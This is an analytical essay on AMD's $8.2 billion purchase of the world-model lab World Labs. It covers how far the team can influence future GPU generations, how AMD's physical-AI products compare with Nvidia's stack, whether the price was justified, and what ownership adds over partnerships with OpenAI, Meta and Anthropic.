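In June 2025, at least 18 months before AMD's 2027 system could go on sale, Su said the company was "already deep in the development" of it (Tom's Hardware, *AMD unwraps 2027 AI plans*). By January 2026, AMD had announced the architecture, manufacturing process and memory type of the MI500, the GPU in that system (Wccftech, *AMD Confirms Next-Gen MI500 Built On An Advanced 2nm Node*, 2026). World Labs joined ten months later, too late to affect the MI500's main features.

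The MI600 series, due in 2028, is harder to judge because AMD has published almost nothing about it. AMD refers to the series' architecture only as "CDNA Next", according to ServeTheHome. If AMD is keeping to the schedule it followed for the 2027 system, it was deep in development of the 2028 one by June 2026, five months before the purchase closed. World Labs could probably influence some details but not the basic plan.

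The GPU after the MI600 is therefore likely to be the first that the team could help shape from an early stage. AMD has promised new products every year until 2030, which would put that GPU in 2029.

| GPU generation | Planned release | Position when World Labs joined | Likely scope for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI400 series | 2026 | On the market | Software |
| MI500 series | 2027 | Main features announced | Software and perhaps late changes to the system |
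| MI600 series | 2028 | Probably well into development | Some details of the chip |
| Next generation | 2029, if AMD keeps its yearly schedule | Not yet announced | Main features |

The dates in the table's first three rows are AMD's, and the last column is an estimate. AMD may be able to change other parts of a system later than it can change the GPU. In 2025, it planned to use its Vulcano networking chips in the 2027 system, but its July 2026 roadmap listed two newer products, Como and Monza. AMD's engineers had also been working with World Labs since 2025, so the MI600 team may have learned about some of the lab's needs through that partnership, before the purchase.

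A wait until 2029 also means World Labs would have to predict what models will look like three or more years from now. Robotics is changing much faster than that. Peter Stone, who chaired the discussion in Austin, said that papers submitted to the conference one month earlier used completely different technology from those submitted six months earlier. Li said she was somewhat nervous about deciding which direction to bet on, and that it was unclear whether researchers had found the fundamental solutions to robotics yet.

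This could be a reason for AMD to have researchers in-house, since they will notice a change of direction before it shows up in customers' orders. It is also a reason to be careful about building a chip around World Labs' current models. A flexible GPU that runs many models fairly well may be a safer product than one that suits its 2026 designs perfectly.

AMD can improve its software much sooner. Engineers can often write and test a faster kernel for the MI455X within weeks or months, and customers who already own the GPU can then install it. World Labs can also adapt its own models to the chip's number formats and memory. In July, AMD introduced ROCm.ai, a set of tools that helps AI coding agents write and tune programs for its GPUs, which should shorten this work further. Any measurable gains from the purchase in 2027 will almost certainly come from software.

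Robotics also offers AMD a quicker way to change some hardware. Su said in Austin that AMD already had a physical AI research team doing early-stage work, and that investing heavily in robotics research would be an important part of Li's job. AMD's robotics development platform, launched in July, combines a CPU, a GPU and a neural network processor with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. World Labs could test a new way of handling a robot's sensors or motors on the FPGA without waiting for AMD to manufacture a new chip, as it would have to for changes to the circuits of the large GPUs that train its models.

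## The analysts' case that AMD needs a full stack to match Nvidia

Analysts have judged the purchase mainly by what it adds to AMD's products. Shrish Pant, a Gartner analyst, told Singal that "AMD can't win just by selling cheaper chips". AMD once competed with Intel as the cheaper option, but Pant thinks that no longer works because "Nvidia won enterprise AI by selling an entire ecosystem". In Pant's view, World Labs lets AMD offer everything from the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for a chip) to physical AI models that customers can use straight away.

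Parv Sharma, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects the deal to narrow AMD's software gap with Nvidia, partly through ROCm and partly by giving AMD its own models and platforms, which would do what Omniverse, Cosmos, GR00T and Isaac do for Nvidia. Sharma also called physical AI "potentially one of the next multi-trillion-dollar opportunities". That figure must include robots, vehicles and much else that AMD does not make. In July, AMD estimated that the whole market for its products, including PCs and data centres, would be about $2 trillion in 2030.

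The press mostly expected the deal to help AMD. Oreskovic thought it would help the company compete as Nvidia expands into physical AI, and The Straits Times reported that it would let AMD provide a variety of models to its data-centre customers. TweakTown (2026), in *AMD's $8.2 billion World Labs deal*, called the purchase a direct answer to Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models, for about $13 billion. AMD had been working with World Labs since 2025, however, so the Hugging Face deal is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The summary of Singal's article also predicted a benefit, but a modest one, with World Labs narrowing Nvidia's lead "a little".

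Analysts had said similar things about AMD's earlier purchases. *AMD Acquisitions Focus On Strengthening AI*, which the research firm Forrester published while AMD's purchase of the server maker ZT Systems was pending, concluded that AMD was building end-to-end capabilities "from chips and systems to open-source software and models". By that standard, AMD had a full stack before it bought World Labs. Pant's standard is higher because it requires models for physical AI in particular.

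### How free software sells chips

Nvidia gives away much of its robotics software and earns the money back on chips. Suppose a start-up building a warehouse robot downloads Nvidia's free simulator and model, which saves it months of work. Its engineers then add their own robot designs, test scenes and code in the formats those tools use. The tools run best on Nvidia's chips, and some run only on them, so the start-up buys Nvidia's chips. Robot and sensor makers publish files for the tools developers use, which makes those tools more useful to the next start-up.

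When a rival later offers a cheaper chip, the start-up has to compare the saving with the cost of moving. If it spends $5 million a year on GPUs, a 20% discount saves $1 million. But if eight engineers, at $250,000 each, need a year to convert and retest its software, moving costs $2 million. The start-up would need two years of savings to recover that, and the engineers would lose a year of work on its robot. An AI lab that spends $5 billion a year would save $1 billion from the same discount, so it could spend $100 million on the conversion and recover it in about five weeks.

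These numbers are invented, but they show why the largest buyers are the easiest for AMD to win. In July, Anthropic agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. It will use its model, Claude, to help AMD's engineers improve ROCm and tune programs for the chips. OpenAI is optimising its models for AMD's GPUs with Triton, its system for writing GPU routines. Neither lab needs a ready-made model from AMD. Pant was talking about enterprise AI, and the argument is much stronger for ordinary companies, which have fewer engineers and smaller budgets.

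AMD tries to make switching from CUDA easier with HIPify, a set of tools that converts CUDA code to run on AMD's GPUs. AMD estimates that HIPify can do 70–80% of the work, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD’s Physical AI Plans Come Into Focus as Company Launches Ryzen Embedded*. In its July announcement of a robotics platform, AMD (2026) also claimed that developers keep 75% of their CUDA code on average. That figure comes from 15 sample programs totaling 1,199 lines, or about 80 lines each. The software for a commercial robot is far longer. AMD acknowledges that results may differ for code with low-level CUDA commands or tuning for a particular chip, both of which are common in programs that must run fast.

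World models can have the same problem. Matrix3D, an open model that generates explorable 3D scenes, came with drawing routines written specifically for CUDA. In a technical post, AMD described how its engineers replaced them with portable routines written in Triton and removed other delays, such as loading the same model repeatedly. Matrix3D didn't run well on AMD GPUs until this work was done. As the owner of World Labs, AMD can make sure such work is finished before World Labs releases a new model.

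World Labs has given AMD mostly models, and free models tie customers to a chipmaker less firmly than free tools do. A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, and a company that wants to run it on another chip needs only software that does the model's calculations on that chip. Developers can already run GR00T N1.5, one of Nvidia's robot models, on AMD hardware. A simulator is harder to replace, because a company's scenes, robot designs and test results all depend on it.

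AMD also tells customers that its robotics products come without "vendor lock-in". If it keeps that promise, it cannot hold on to customers the way Nvidia does. Open models could still help AMD by removing a reason to choose Nvidia. AMD would then have to win each sale on price and performance, which is closer to its old position than Pant's argument suggests.

### Nvidia's products for physical AI

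Each of the four products Sharma named covers a different part of building a robot, and Nvidia sells the chips for all of it.

Omniverse is a set of software libraries for building detailed 3D simulations of real places, often called digital twins. It combines realistic rendering with a physics engine, and uses OpenUSD, an open file format from Pixar, so designs from different programs can be combined in one scene. BMW, for example, used Omniverse to plan its plant in Debrecen, Hungary, before production started there. Since 2025 the libraries have included NuRec, which turns camera footage of a real place into Gaussian splats, so Nvidia has its own version of one of the things Marble and Atlas do.

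Cosmos is Nvidia's family of world models. The first Cosmos paper, from January 2025, described models that take text, images or earlier video and generate video of what will happen next. Nvidia collected about 20 million hours of video, cut it into roughly 100 million clips for the main stage of training, and used 10,000 of its H100 GPUs for three months. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, the same number as Atlas. Nvidia meant developers to adapt these general models, and it showed versions that responded to camera movements, a robot arm's commands and a car's path.

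Nvidia has since added to the Cosmos family. Cosmos Transfer makes a plain simulation look like real footage and can change the weather or lighting. Cosmos Reason answers questions about what is happening in a video and what a robot should do next. Late in 2025, Nvidia released Cosmos Predict 2.5, which was trained on 200 million clips and does what three earlier models did. In March 2026 it announced Cosmos 3, which combines generating scenes, reasoning about them and simulating actions.

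Atlas, with its exact camera positions and splats, suits a customer who wants a fixed, consistent place, while Nvidia's Cosmos is better suited to showing how a scene changes as a robot or vehicle acts. Nvidia's world models are more open for now. Developers have been able to download Cosmos models and use them commercially since January 2025, whereas World Labs does not plan to release Atlas's weights until early 2027.

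Isaac is Nvidia's set of tools for robot developers. Isaac Sim, built on Omniverse, simulates a robot, its sensors and its surroundings. Isaac Lab trains a policy by running thousands of copies of a task at once, and Isaac ROS provides fast routines for ROS 2, the free software framework that many robots use. Nvidia also developed Newton, a newer physics engine for robotics, with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Nvidia has published much of Isaac's code, but Isaac Sim runs only on Nvidia's RTX GPUs, which have dedicated circuits for ray tracing. World Labs and Lightwheel published a workflow for loading Marble scenes into Isaac Sim, so a customer who follows it needs an Nvidia GPU.

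GR00T is Nvidia's family of general models for controlling robots, especially humanoid ones. The first, GR00T N1, came out in March 2025 with about 2 billion parameters. One part of the model processes camera images and the instruction about ten times a second to determine what the task requires, and the other turns this into smooth movements at a much higher rate. Nvidia generated 780,000 artificial demonstrations for it in 11 hours, equal to about nine months of continuous human demonstrations. Adding them to the real ones improved performance by 40%. Nvidia's simulation tools therefore supplied some of the training data for its robot model, which is the kind of advantage a full stack can bring.

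Nvidia has since brought world models and robot models closer together. GR00T N2, which it previewed in March 2026, predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. If this approach succeeds, having a good world model will help a company build a robot model, and World Labs will be worth more to AMD.

Nvidia sells small computers called Jetson that run inside the robot. The Jetson T5000 has 128 gigabytes of memory, draws between 40 and 130 watts, and performs about 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at its peak. Developers can train a policy on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, test it in Isaac Sim and load it onto a Jetson, using CUDA throughout.

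Nvidia does not supply everything itself and also works with start-ups such as Wayve, which Oreskovic noted has built world models for self-driving cars. Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia the website where many developers find models. AMD's new robotics software also draws on Hugging Face's collection, so AMD would depend on a website owned by its main rival.

### AMD's range before and after the purchase

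AMD already had more of these layers than the analysts implied in their comments on World Labs. Through Xilinx, its reprogrammable processors had been in robots for years, reading sensors and controlling motors. In July it set out to supply the main computer as well, with a new chip called the Ryzen AI Embedded X100. KV Thanjavur Bhaaskar, AMD's robotics lead for embedded chips, said in Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC* (2026) that the company was now "going after the brain of the robot".

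AMD claims that its X100 is up to 3.4 times more reliable than the Jetson T5000 at issuing commands on time, leaves up to 1.6 times more CPU cores free, and has room for up to 2.3 times as many AI agents. AMD commissioned the studies behind all three figures. The first two come from a mini PC with a similar processor, which the testers configured to match an X100, and the third comes from a model of 455 possible workflows. The figures suggest that AMD has a strong CPU for robots, but none of them compares how fast the two products run an AI model. AMD gives a speed only for the X100, which it says chooses an action in under 100 milliseconds with Pi0.5, a vision-language-action model (one that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements).

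AMD's robotics software is much younger than Nvidia's. By July, engineers had been working on the AMD Robotics Software Suite for about nine months. AMD was starting with two software development kits, one for core robotics and one for physical AI in general, and planned others for audio and for handling objects. ServeTheHome expected the work to take years. AMD has also signed up about 30 partners for a programme that it said would cover simulation and training as well as control. It described the programme as "model-agnostic", meaning that partners can choose their own models. Two months before AMD agreed to buy World Labs, Phil Solis, an analyst at IDC, told Fierce Sensors that AMD was making its robotics products "capable, targeted, and friendly to the vast open-source robotics community".

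AMD has no simulator comparable to Isaac Sim, so its engineers use simulators made by others. AMD's *Robotics Blogs* describe a project that used AMD's data-centre GPUs to train a policy to pick up an object in a version of the free physics engine MuJoCo. The policy then worked on a real robot arm. Another project connects MuJoCo to the game engine Unreal through Schola, AMD's training tool.

The most complete example is *Real2Sim2Real for Vision Language Action Manipulation*, a paper that describes training, simulating and running robot policies entirely on AMD hardware. One demonstration used a policy to control a real Franka robot arm. Another combined splat scans of real places with Genesis, an open-source physics engine, to produce training data. The paper shows that this work can be done without CUDA, but the developers had to assemble the tools themselves, whereas Nvidia's customers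 can start with tools that already work together.

AMD already had a world model, *Micro-World*, which generates scenes that respond to the user's actions. AMD released its weights, code and some of its data. AMD built it on Wan2.1, a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, while World Labs trained Atlas from scratch. AMD has since described a real-time successor, Micro-World 2, in one of its *Posts tagged GenAI*. It also has an open language model, which it presented in *Introducing Instella-MoE*. Buying World Labs replaced AMD's small world-model research effort with a well-known team, a commercial product and a much stronger model.

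The table compares the two companies' ranges for physical AI.

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD before World Labs | What World Labs adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre hardware | GPUs and complete racks | Instinct GPUs and Helios | Nothing yet |
| GPU software | CUDA | ROCm | Nothing yet, though its models may prompt faster routines |
| World models | Cosmos | Micro-World | Marble and Atlas |
| Simulation platform | Omniverse and Isaac Sim | None of its own; open-source and partners' simulators | SceniX's method and team, but no public platform |
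| Tools for robot developers | Isaac Lab and Isaac ROS | Robotics Software Suite, at an early stage | Nothing yet |
| General robot model | GR00T | None of its own; other developers' models | Policies for single tasks, but no general model |
| Computer inside the robot | Jetson | X100 chips and FPGAs | Nothing yet |

World Labs clearly strengthens one layer of AMD's stack, world models. Deutscher (2026), in *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*, pointed out that Atlas can make a virtual copy of a factory or warehouse, including its conveyor belts. That would save AMD's robotics customers a lot of work in building training environments. They would still need a physics simulator for the robot to practise in, and many would want a general robot model to start from. AMD has no product of its own in either layer.

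SceniX's engineers could help with both. But turning their method into something like Isaac Sim would mean supporting many kinds of robots and sensors, writing documentation and fixing other companies' problems for years. A lab of about 70 people could not do this and keep up its research, so AMD would have to assign many more engineers or rely on partners.

### What AMD and World Labs have promised

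AMD promised less in its September announcement than Pant described. In the text Gibson reported, AMD said that the World Labs team would continue to focus on model research and that the deal advanced its strategy of supplying "AI infrastructure for an open ecosystem". It did not mention a simulator, robot model or bundle of products there. Su told Bloomberg that a company builds a better system if it understands more of it "end to end", but that is a point about design, since a chipmaker can study every layer of the stack without selling all of them.

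World Labs' own statement is better evidence for the analysts' reading. It called bringing together the companies' hardware and software, foundation models and applications "a natural fit", and it promised an open ecosystem that would include platforms. Customers use applications and platforms directly, so offering them would go further than advising chip designers. AMD had shown a similar interest when its investment arm announced its part in the February funding round, praising World Labs for turning world models into products that developers and creators can use.

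AMD had also begun presenting its CPUs, GPUs, networking and software to businesses as parts of one platform instead of separately, according to Forrester's *AMD’s AI Strategy Is Shifting From Chips To Systems*. Adding models would be a logical next step. Based on World Labs' statement and AMD's recent behavior, AMD probably wants a fuller range of products for physical AI, though it gave a different reason for this purchase.

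AMD has not yet announced a product that combines World Labs' models with its own chips or robotics software. In the weeks after the deal closed, it posted news about supercomputers, cloud customers and a competition on robot safety. The first test may come in early 2027, when Atlas's code and weights come out. Robotics developers will then be able to see whether the model runs well on AMD's GPUs from the start, whether it connects to a simulator that doesn't need Nvidia's GPUs, and whether its licence is as generous as the one for Cosmos.

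## Objections to the price

AMD paid about $8.2 billion for World Labs, which was less than three years old, employed about 70 people and had not published its revenue. Investors had reportedly valued it at around $5 billion seven months before the announcement. These figures support a serious argument that AMD overpaid, although parts of that argument have good answers.

### The rise in World Labs' valuation

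World Labs' first large funding round, in September 2024, valued it at $1 billion, according to TMTPost's *AMD82亿美元收购李飞飞WorldLab，为什么是现在？*, an essay on a Chinese technology news site. The company raised another $1 billion in February 2026 without disclosing a valuation. The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* noted that Bloomberg had earlier reported talks at about $5 billion, and some later accounts, including Deutscher's, give that figure as the round's valuation. AMD therefore paid about 64% more than the reported February valuation and more than eight times the 2024 one.

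The real premium may have been smaller. Investors quote a start-up's value either before or after adding the new money. If the $5 billion did not include the $1 billion that World Labs was raising, the company was worth $6 billion once the round closed, and AMD paid 37% more than that. AMD also acquired whatever money World Labs had left. If that was $700 million, AMD would have paid $7.5 billion for the business itself.

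World Labs had also grown since February, buying SceniX in July and introducing Atlas 27 days before the sale. TMTPost thinks the company sold when it could get the highest price, with a new flagship model and strong interest in physical AI. Atlas had no independent benchmark yet, but AMD had worked with the lab for more than a year and probably knew more about the model than the public did.

World Labs had reasons to accept a lower price, too. Google and Nvidia train their world models on their own chips, and Nvidia gives Cosmos away, which makes it harder for an independent lab to charge for a similar model. TMTPost lists these pressures among World Labs' reasons for selling. They probably helped AMD in the negotiations, unless another company was ready to bid.

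### Employees, revenue and comparable companies

The price works out to about $117 million for each of World Labs' roughly 70 employees. This is a crude measure, because AMD also bought models, code, data and cash, but those assets had cost far less to create than AMD paid. World Labs had raised about $1.23 billion in its two main rounds, and AMD paid nearly seven times that. AMD could have set up a large world-model lab of its own for a fraction of the price.

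The usual reply is that money alone can't produce such a lab quickly. Few researchers have trained a competitive world model, and the people at World Labs already work well together. TMTPost doubts that AMD could have caught up within one or two years by building a team from scratch. The $1.23 billion figure also doesn't account for the risk of failure. Investors in 2024 did not know whether World Labs would produce anything useful, but AMD could see Marble and Atlas before it agreed to pay.

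AMD had other options, however. Oreskovic called World Labs one of several richly funded start-ups working on world models. Another is AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, launched in March. The scarcity of researchers better explains why a good team is expensive than why AMD paid this particular price.

World Labs' revenue is unknown. It has a commercial product, Marble, but TMTPost describes the company as having no revenue at scale and says it has not disclosed any sales figures for Atlas. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, or 86 times its estimated annual revenue of about $150 million. Even at that high ratio, World Labs would have needed about $95 million a year in revenue to justify its price. Hugging Face also brings Nvidia 18 million developers and 200,000 business users, an audience that World Labs does not have.

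TMTPost argues that sales are the wrong test because AMD did not buy World Labs for its revenue. That is fair, since AMD can profit from the lab by selling more chips. But the extra profit still has to be large enough. If *r* is the yearly return that shareholders want and *t* is the number of years before the benefits begin, then:

required yearly profit = price × *r* × (1 + *r*)^*t*

To earn a 10% return on the price, AMD would need $820 million in extra profit every year, starting immediately. If it keeps 25 cents of each additional dollar of sales as profit, that would take about $3.3 billion in extra annual sales. If the benefits instead begin in 2029, when AMD could release the first GPU that World Labs helped shape from an early stage, the three-year wait would raise the annual requirement to about $1.1 billion in profit, or $4.4 billion in sales.

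The return and profit margin here are only assumptions, but they give an idea of the scale. Sales of $4.4 billion would be roughly 0.2% of the $2 trillion market that AMD expects in 2030. A slightly better GPU could win that much business. But it would be hard to prove that World Labs was responsible, so AMD's shareholders may never know whether the purchase paid for itself.

The deal looks expensive compared with the prices of other world-model companies. PsiBot, a Chinese developer, is valued at $1.48 billion, according to a report Dina linked to, so AMD paid about five and a half times as much for World Labs. The comparison is loose because a funding round prices a minority stake, while AMD bought the whole company, and buyers usually pay extra for control. PsiBot also has different products and works in a different market.

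### The cost of waiting

TMTPost argues that if AMD had waited, a rival could have pushed the price of World Labs even higher or bought it first. It lists several other large AI deals from the same September. SpaceX bought the coding company Anysphere for $60 billion, Stripe paid more than $7 billion for OpenRouter, which directs requests to different AI models, and Qualcomm paid nearly $4 billion for the software company Modular. Nvidia also bought the model developer Poolside for $6 billion.

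The same deals could equally mean that AMD bought when AI companies were most expensive. Other buyers also paid high prices, but they may have overpaid too.

TMTPost also argues that AMD needed World Labs' knowledge while still defining its next chips. It was already too late to change the main features of the 2027 generation, but if AMD had waited a few more months, it could have lost influence over the generation after that and left its software engineers with less time to prepare for new models.

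TMTPost cites ATI, the graphics-chip company that AMD bought in 2006 and built its present GPU business on. Few people could have predicted how valuable GPUs would be for AI. But ATI already made chips that AMD could sell, and one purchase that succeeded over twenty years is weak evidence of the right price for another.

### Paying in shares

The companies fixed the value of the payment, and AMD calculated the number of shares from a ten-day average of its share price before the closing. At an average of $600, $8.2 billion would have required 13.7 million shares, and at $500, 16.4 million. This protected World Labs' owners against a fall in AMD's stock before the deal closed, but it shifted the risk to AMD's existing shareholders, because a lower price would have forced AMD to issue more shares.

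AMD issued 14,978,322 shares, 권 reported, citing the company's securities filing. AMD's annual report (2026) listed 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on 30 January. The new shares equal about 0.92% of that total, so an investor who owned 1% of AMD before the deal would own about 0.991% afterwards. AMD's share count will have changed somewhat since January, but the dilution would be small for any likely count.

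Existing shareholders gave up about $8 billion worth of AMD and need to get at least that much back from the deal. Supporters can reasonably point out that this was only a few percent of AMD's shares. But AMD is so large that it could buy almost any start-up for a few percent, so the small percentage doesn't settle whether the price was fair.

Dividing $8.2 billion by the number of new shares gives about $547, which looks like AMD's average share price before the closing. The true average may have been lower, because AMD already owned part of World Labs and had no reason to issue shares to itself. If it held 5%, for example, and the $8.2 billion covered the whole company, the other owners received $7.79 billion, or about $520 per new share.

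Employee stock could affect the sum in the same way. A buyer often replaces employees' unvested shares and options (those they have not yet earned the right to keep) with awards of its own stock. These awards may count towards the purchase price even though the buyer issues the shares later. The $8.2 billion is also rounded.

TMTPost sees AMD's high share price as an advantage. The stock rose more than 30% in September, and the company's value reached about $1 trillion. A buyer with expensive stock can pay with fewer shares, and if the stock later proves overpriced and falls, the sellers will share the loss.

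However, AMD set the number of shares in November, so the September peak helped only if the price held. On January's share count, a value of $1 trillion is about $613 a share. The $547 price is well below that, so AMD probably issued more shares than it would have at the peak. The enthusiasm for AI that raised AMD's share price may also have raised the price of World Labs, which would cancel some of the advantage.

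Paying cash would have been difficult but not impossible. AMD had $5.09 billion in cash and cash equivalents on 27 June, which TMTPost considers too little to make a cash purchase feasible. But that figure excludes longer-term investments, and a company of AMD's size could have borrowed the rest. Paying in shares let AMD keep its money for other uses but increased its share count. Nvidia had the money to reduce its own share count, and increased its share buyback programme by $150 billion, to $235 billion, on the day AMD announced the deal.

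### Keeping the researchers

The price per employee matters more if the employees can leave. AMD owns World Labs' code and models, but it also wanted the researchers' judgment about future models, which was much of the reason for the purchase and which it would lose if they left. If 20 of the 70 employees left, AMD would have paid $164 million for each one who stayed.

Nvidia planned for this problem in its Hugging Face deal. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to shareholders, and up to about $1 billion in stock is for employees who join Nvidia and stay. AMD does not appear to have announced a similar plan for World Labs, but it may have one, since companies often put such terms in individual contracts or make founders wait several years for some of their shares.

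Li and two of her co-founders are staying to lead the team, and the researchers are keeping their own projects, which should help them accept the change of owner. But other AI companies will keep trying to hire the researchers. TMTPost compared World Labs to a famous military academy whose graduates rivals could lure away at any time, and argued that selling the whole team to a large company was the most efficient solution. Employees whose shares became valuable in the sale may also feel less need to stay.

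### How investors reacted

AMD's shares fell 3.61% on Monday 28 September, the day it announced the deal, but probably not because of the announcement. AMD seems to have made the announcement after the stock market closed, since *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2bn* (Holloway, 2026), an early report, appeared at 4:29 p.m. New York time, almost half an hour after the close. TMTPost, however, took the fall as a sign that investors doubted the deal.

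AMD's shares were roughly flat on the evening of the news, Oreskovic reported, and up 0.4% before the market opened on Tuesday. Rosenblatt, an investment firm, kept its buy rating on AMD's stock and its $700 price target, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD’s $8.2 Billion AI Bet Comes With a $1 Trillion Valuation Problem*. The firm thought the purchase could expand AMD's abilities in software, modelling and simulation.

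None of this is strong evidence that the price was right. AMD was worth $1 trillion and was spending about 0.8% of that on World Labs. Even if investors had thought World Labs was worthless, AMD's shares should have fallen by only about 0.8%, which is less than they move on many days.

### Nvidia's stake

Some of AMD's payment probably went to Nvidia. Nvidia had invested in World Labs' February round, and Deutscher expected it to make a significant return. The size of Nvidia's stake is not public, and neither is what it did with any AMD shares it received. Each $100 million invested in the round became about $164 million in AMD stock if the February valuation was $5 billion including the new money, or about $137 million if it was $6 billion. Autodesk, which invested $200 million according to a Bloomberg report that The Decoder cited, would have received between $273 million and $328 million.

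Enriching its main competitor is awkward for AMD, but the amounts are too small to affect their rivalry. Even if Nvidia had owned 10% of World Labs, that stake would have become only about 0.09% of AMD, too little to give Nvidia any real influence. AMD also benefited from the rise in World Labs' value, because it had bought part of the company before the price reached $8.2 billion.

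## Could AMD have learned the same as a partner?

AMD already held shares in World Labs before the purchase and had worked with its engineers since 2025, so it paid the $8.2 billion only for what ownership adds to that relationship. A chipmaker can learn a lot about AI workloads as a partner. AMD does so through its agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which are far larger than World Labs and which it does not control.

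### What AMD's largest customers tell it

OpenAI was advising AMD on chip design before it signed a large order. CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450* reports that Su, in a June 2025 speech, called OpenAI a "very early design partner" for the MI450, the GPU family that includes the MI455X. She said OpenAI had given significant feedback on what next-generation training and inference would require.

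In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy several generations of AMD's GPUs, which will together draw 6 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. According to AMD (2025), the companies would also share technical expertise "to optimize their product roadmaps".

AMD described the exchange in more detail after an event in July 2026. OpenAI tells AMD how its models are changing, where bottlenecks are appearing and what future training and inference will need. AMD wrote that this advice helped shape the MI400 generation and continues as the company works on the MI500. OpenAI's engineers had access to Helios for several months before deployment, and the two teams share data and debug together. They also work on Triton, Gluon (an OpenAI language that gives engineers closer control of the GPU) and the compiler.

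That is almost exactly the insight AMD said it would get from World Labs, and it is the best evidence that a chipmaker can learn from a lab without buying it. However, AMD and OpenAI both benefit from presenting their partnership as close, and in its account AMD does not name any MI400 feature that came from OpenAI.

Meta's agreement goes further in one respect. In February 2026, Meta agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with a custom version of the MI450 that AMD optimised for Meta's workloads. AMD (2026) announced that the two companies are aligning their plans for chips, systems and software. They had already jointly developed the Helios rack design through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. As a customer, Meta therefore influenced both a GPU and the rack that holds it.

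Anthropic's July 2026 agreement with AMD is narrower. In its announcement, AMD (2026) does not promise shared roadmaps or joint chip design. The agreement does include using Claude to improve ROCm, and AMD will adopt Claude widely in its engineering teams. The first of up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs is due to start running in the first half of 2027. AMD will still learn which of Claude's operations run slowly on its GPUs, but it may hear less about the models Anthropic plans to build in 2029.

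| Customer | Size of order | Technical exchange promised | Financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | Shared expertise on product roadmaps; joint work on hardware and software | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | Up to 6 gigawatts | Custom GPU; aligned plans for chips, systems and software | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | Use of Claude to tune programs and develop ROCm | AMD to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

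A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price. OpenAI and Meta can each earn more than ten times as many AMD shares as World Labs' owners received, but they earn them mainly by buying GPUs, and AMD expects tens of billions of dollars in revenue from OpenAI alone. The warrants also give both customers a reason to help AMD make better chips, because the shares will be worth more if AMD succeeds.

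However, OpenAI can tell AMD's competitors the same things about its future models. Futurum's *AMD OpenAI Partnership* noted that OpenAI also has a 10-gigawatt partnership with another supplier.

### How OpenAI's models changed AMD's circuits

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a technical report that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, reports gains of up to 14% in a combined score for power, performance and area (PPA) on key blocks of one of AMD's GPU designs. Several news articles that month, including Ferreira's (2026) *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, gave 14% as the improvement to the GPU design, but the figure applies to those blocks, not the whole chip.

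Engineers design a circuit by writing code that states what data moves through it at each clock tick and what calculations happen on the way. Design software then turns the code into logic gates. Two versions of the code can produce the same answers while one needs fewer gates or finishes sooner. OpenAI's models rewrote parts of AMD's code, and engineers used software from the chip-design toolmaker Synopsys to check that the circuits behaved the same way.

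Companies can combine power, performance and area in different ways. Suppose a team divides a block's speed by its power multiplied by its area, with the old design scoring 1. A new version that is 5% faster and needs 4% less power and 4% less area would score:

1.05 ÷ (0.96 × 0.96) = 1.14

That is a 14% improvement. A version with the same speed and power but 12% less area would get the same score, because 1 ÷ 0.88 is also about 1.14. 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how much of the gain came from speed, power or area. Customers should therefore not expect a GPU that runs 14% faster. The gain for the whole chip also depends on how much of it the block takes up. If the block covers a tenth of the chip and shrinks by 12%, the chip shrinks by only 1.2%.

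The result is still impressive because AMD's engineers had already spent years refining these designs. OpenAI estimated that the project made about a year's normal progress in less than five months. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), AMD put some of the changes into a chip design it recently sent for manufacturing and others into the files for later products. Key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU also improved, by less than 10%. AMD has not said which products will include the changes.

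An outside partner has therefore changed the inside of AMD's chips. But OpenAI's models served as a design tool. They improved the efficiency of circuits AMD had already chosen and did not help it work out which circuits future AI programs would need. World Labs' models generate scenes and would be no use for this work, so the 14% result is weak evidence about whether AMD should have bought World Labs.

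### The gap in robotics and simulation

AMD's largest AI customers mostly teach it about language models and the agents built on them. In its July 2026 announcement, AMD described work on GPT-class models with OpenAI and on Claude with Anthropic, and referred more generally to Meta's workloads. It did not mention robotics or simulation for any of the three. Meta could teach AMD something about both, because it has developed a world model, V-JEPA 2, and tested it on robot arms. But when Meta placed its order, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said it was meant to deploy efficient inference and deliver "personal superintelligence".

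World Labs fills this gap with a robotics team that has experience in physics simulation and in moving policies onto real robots. AMD is unlikely to learn much about either from tuning a chatbot. The team can also argue for the needs of a market that has no customer ordering 6 gigawatts of chips yet. Without the team, AMD's engineers might put language models first in every decision just because the companies that build them place the largest orders.

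If robotics and simulation turn out to need only a small share of the world's large GPUs, AMD would lose money by redesigning those GPUs to suit them. AMD could already learn about these fields through its partnership with World Labs, so its need to learn explains why it wanted to work with the lab, but not why it had to own it.

### What ownership adds

AMD can now see World Labs' unfinished work, including experiments that fail. A start-up tends to show a partner the models it is ready to optimise, after it has settled most of the design. Failed experiments can be just as useful to a chipmaker, since a researcher may have dropped a good idea only because current GPUs ran it too slowly. OpenAI's advice on the MI400 shows that a partner can share plans early, but the partner chooses which plans to share.

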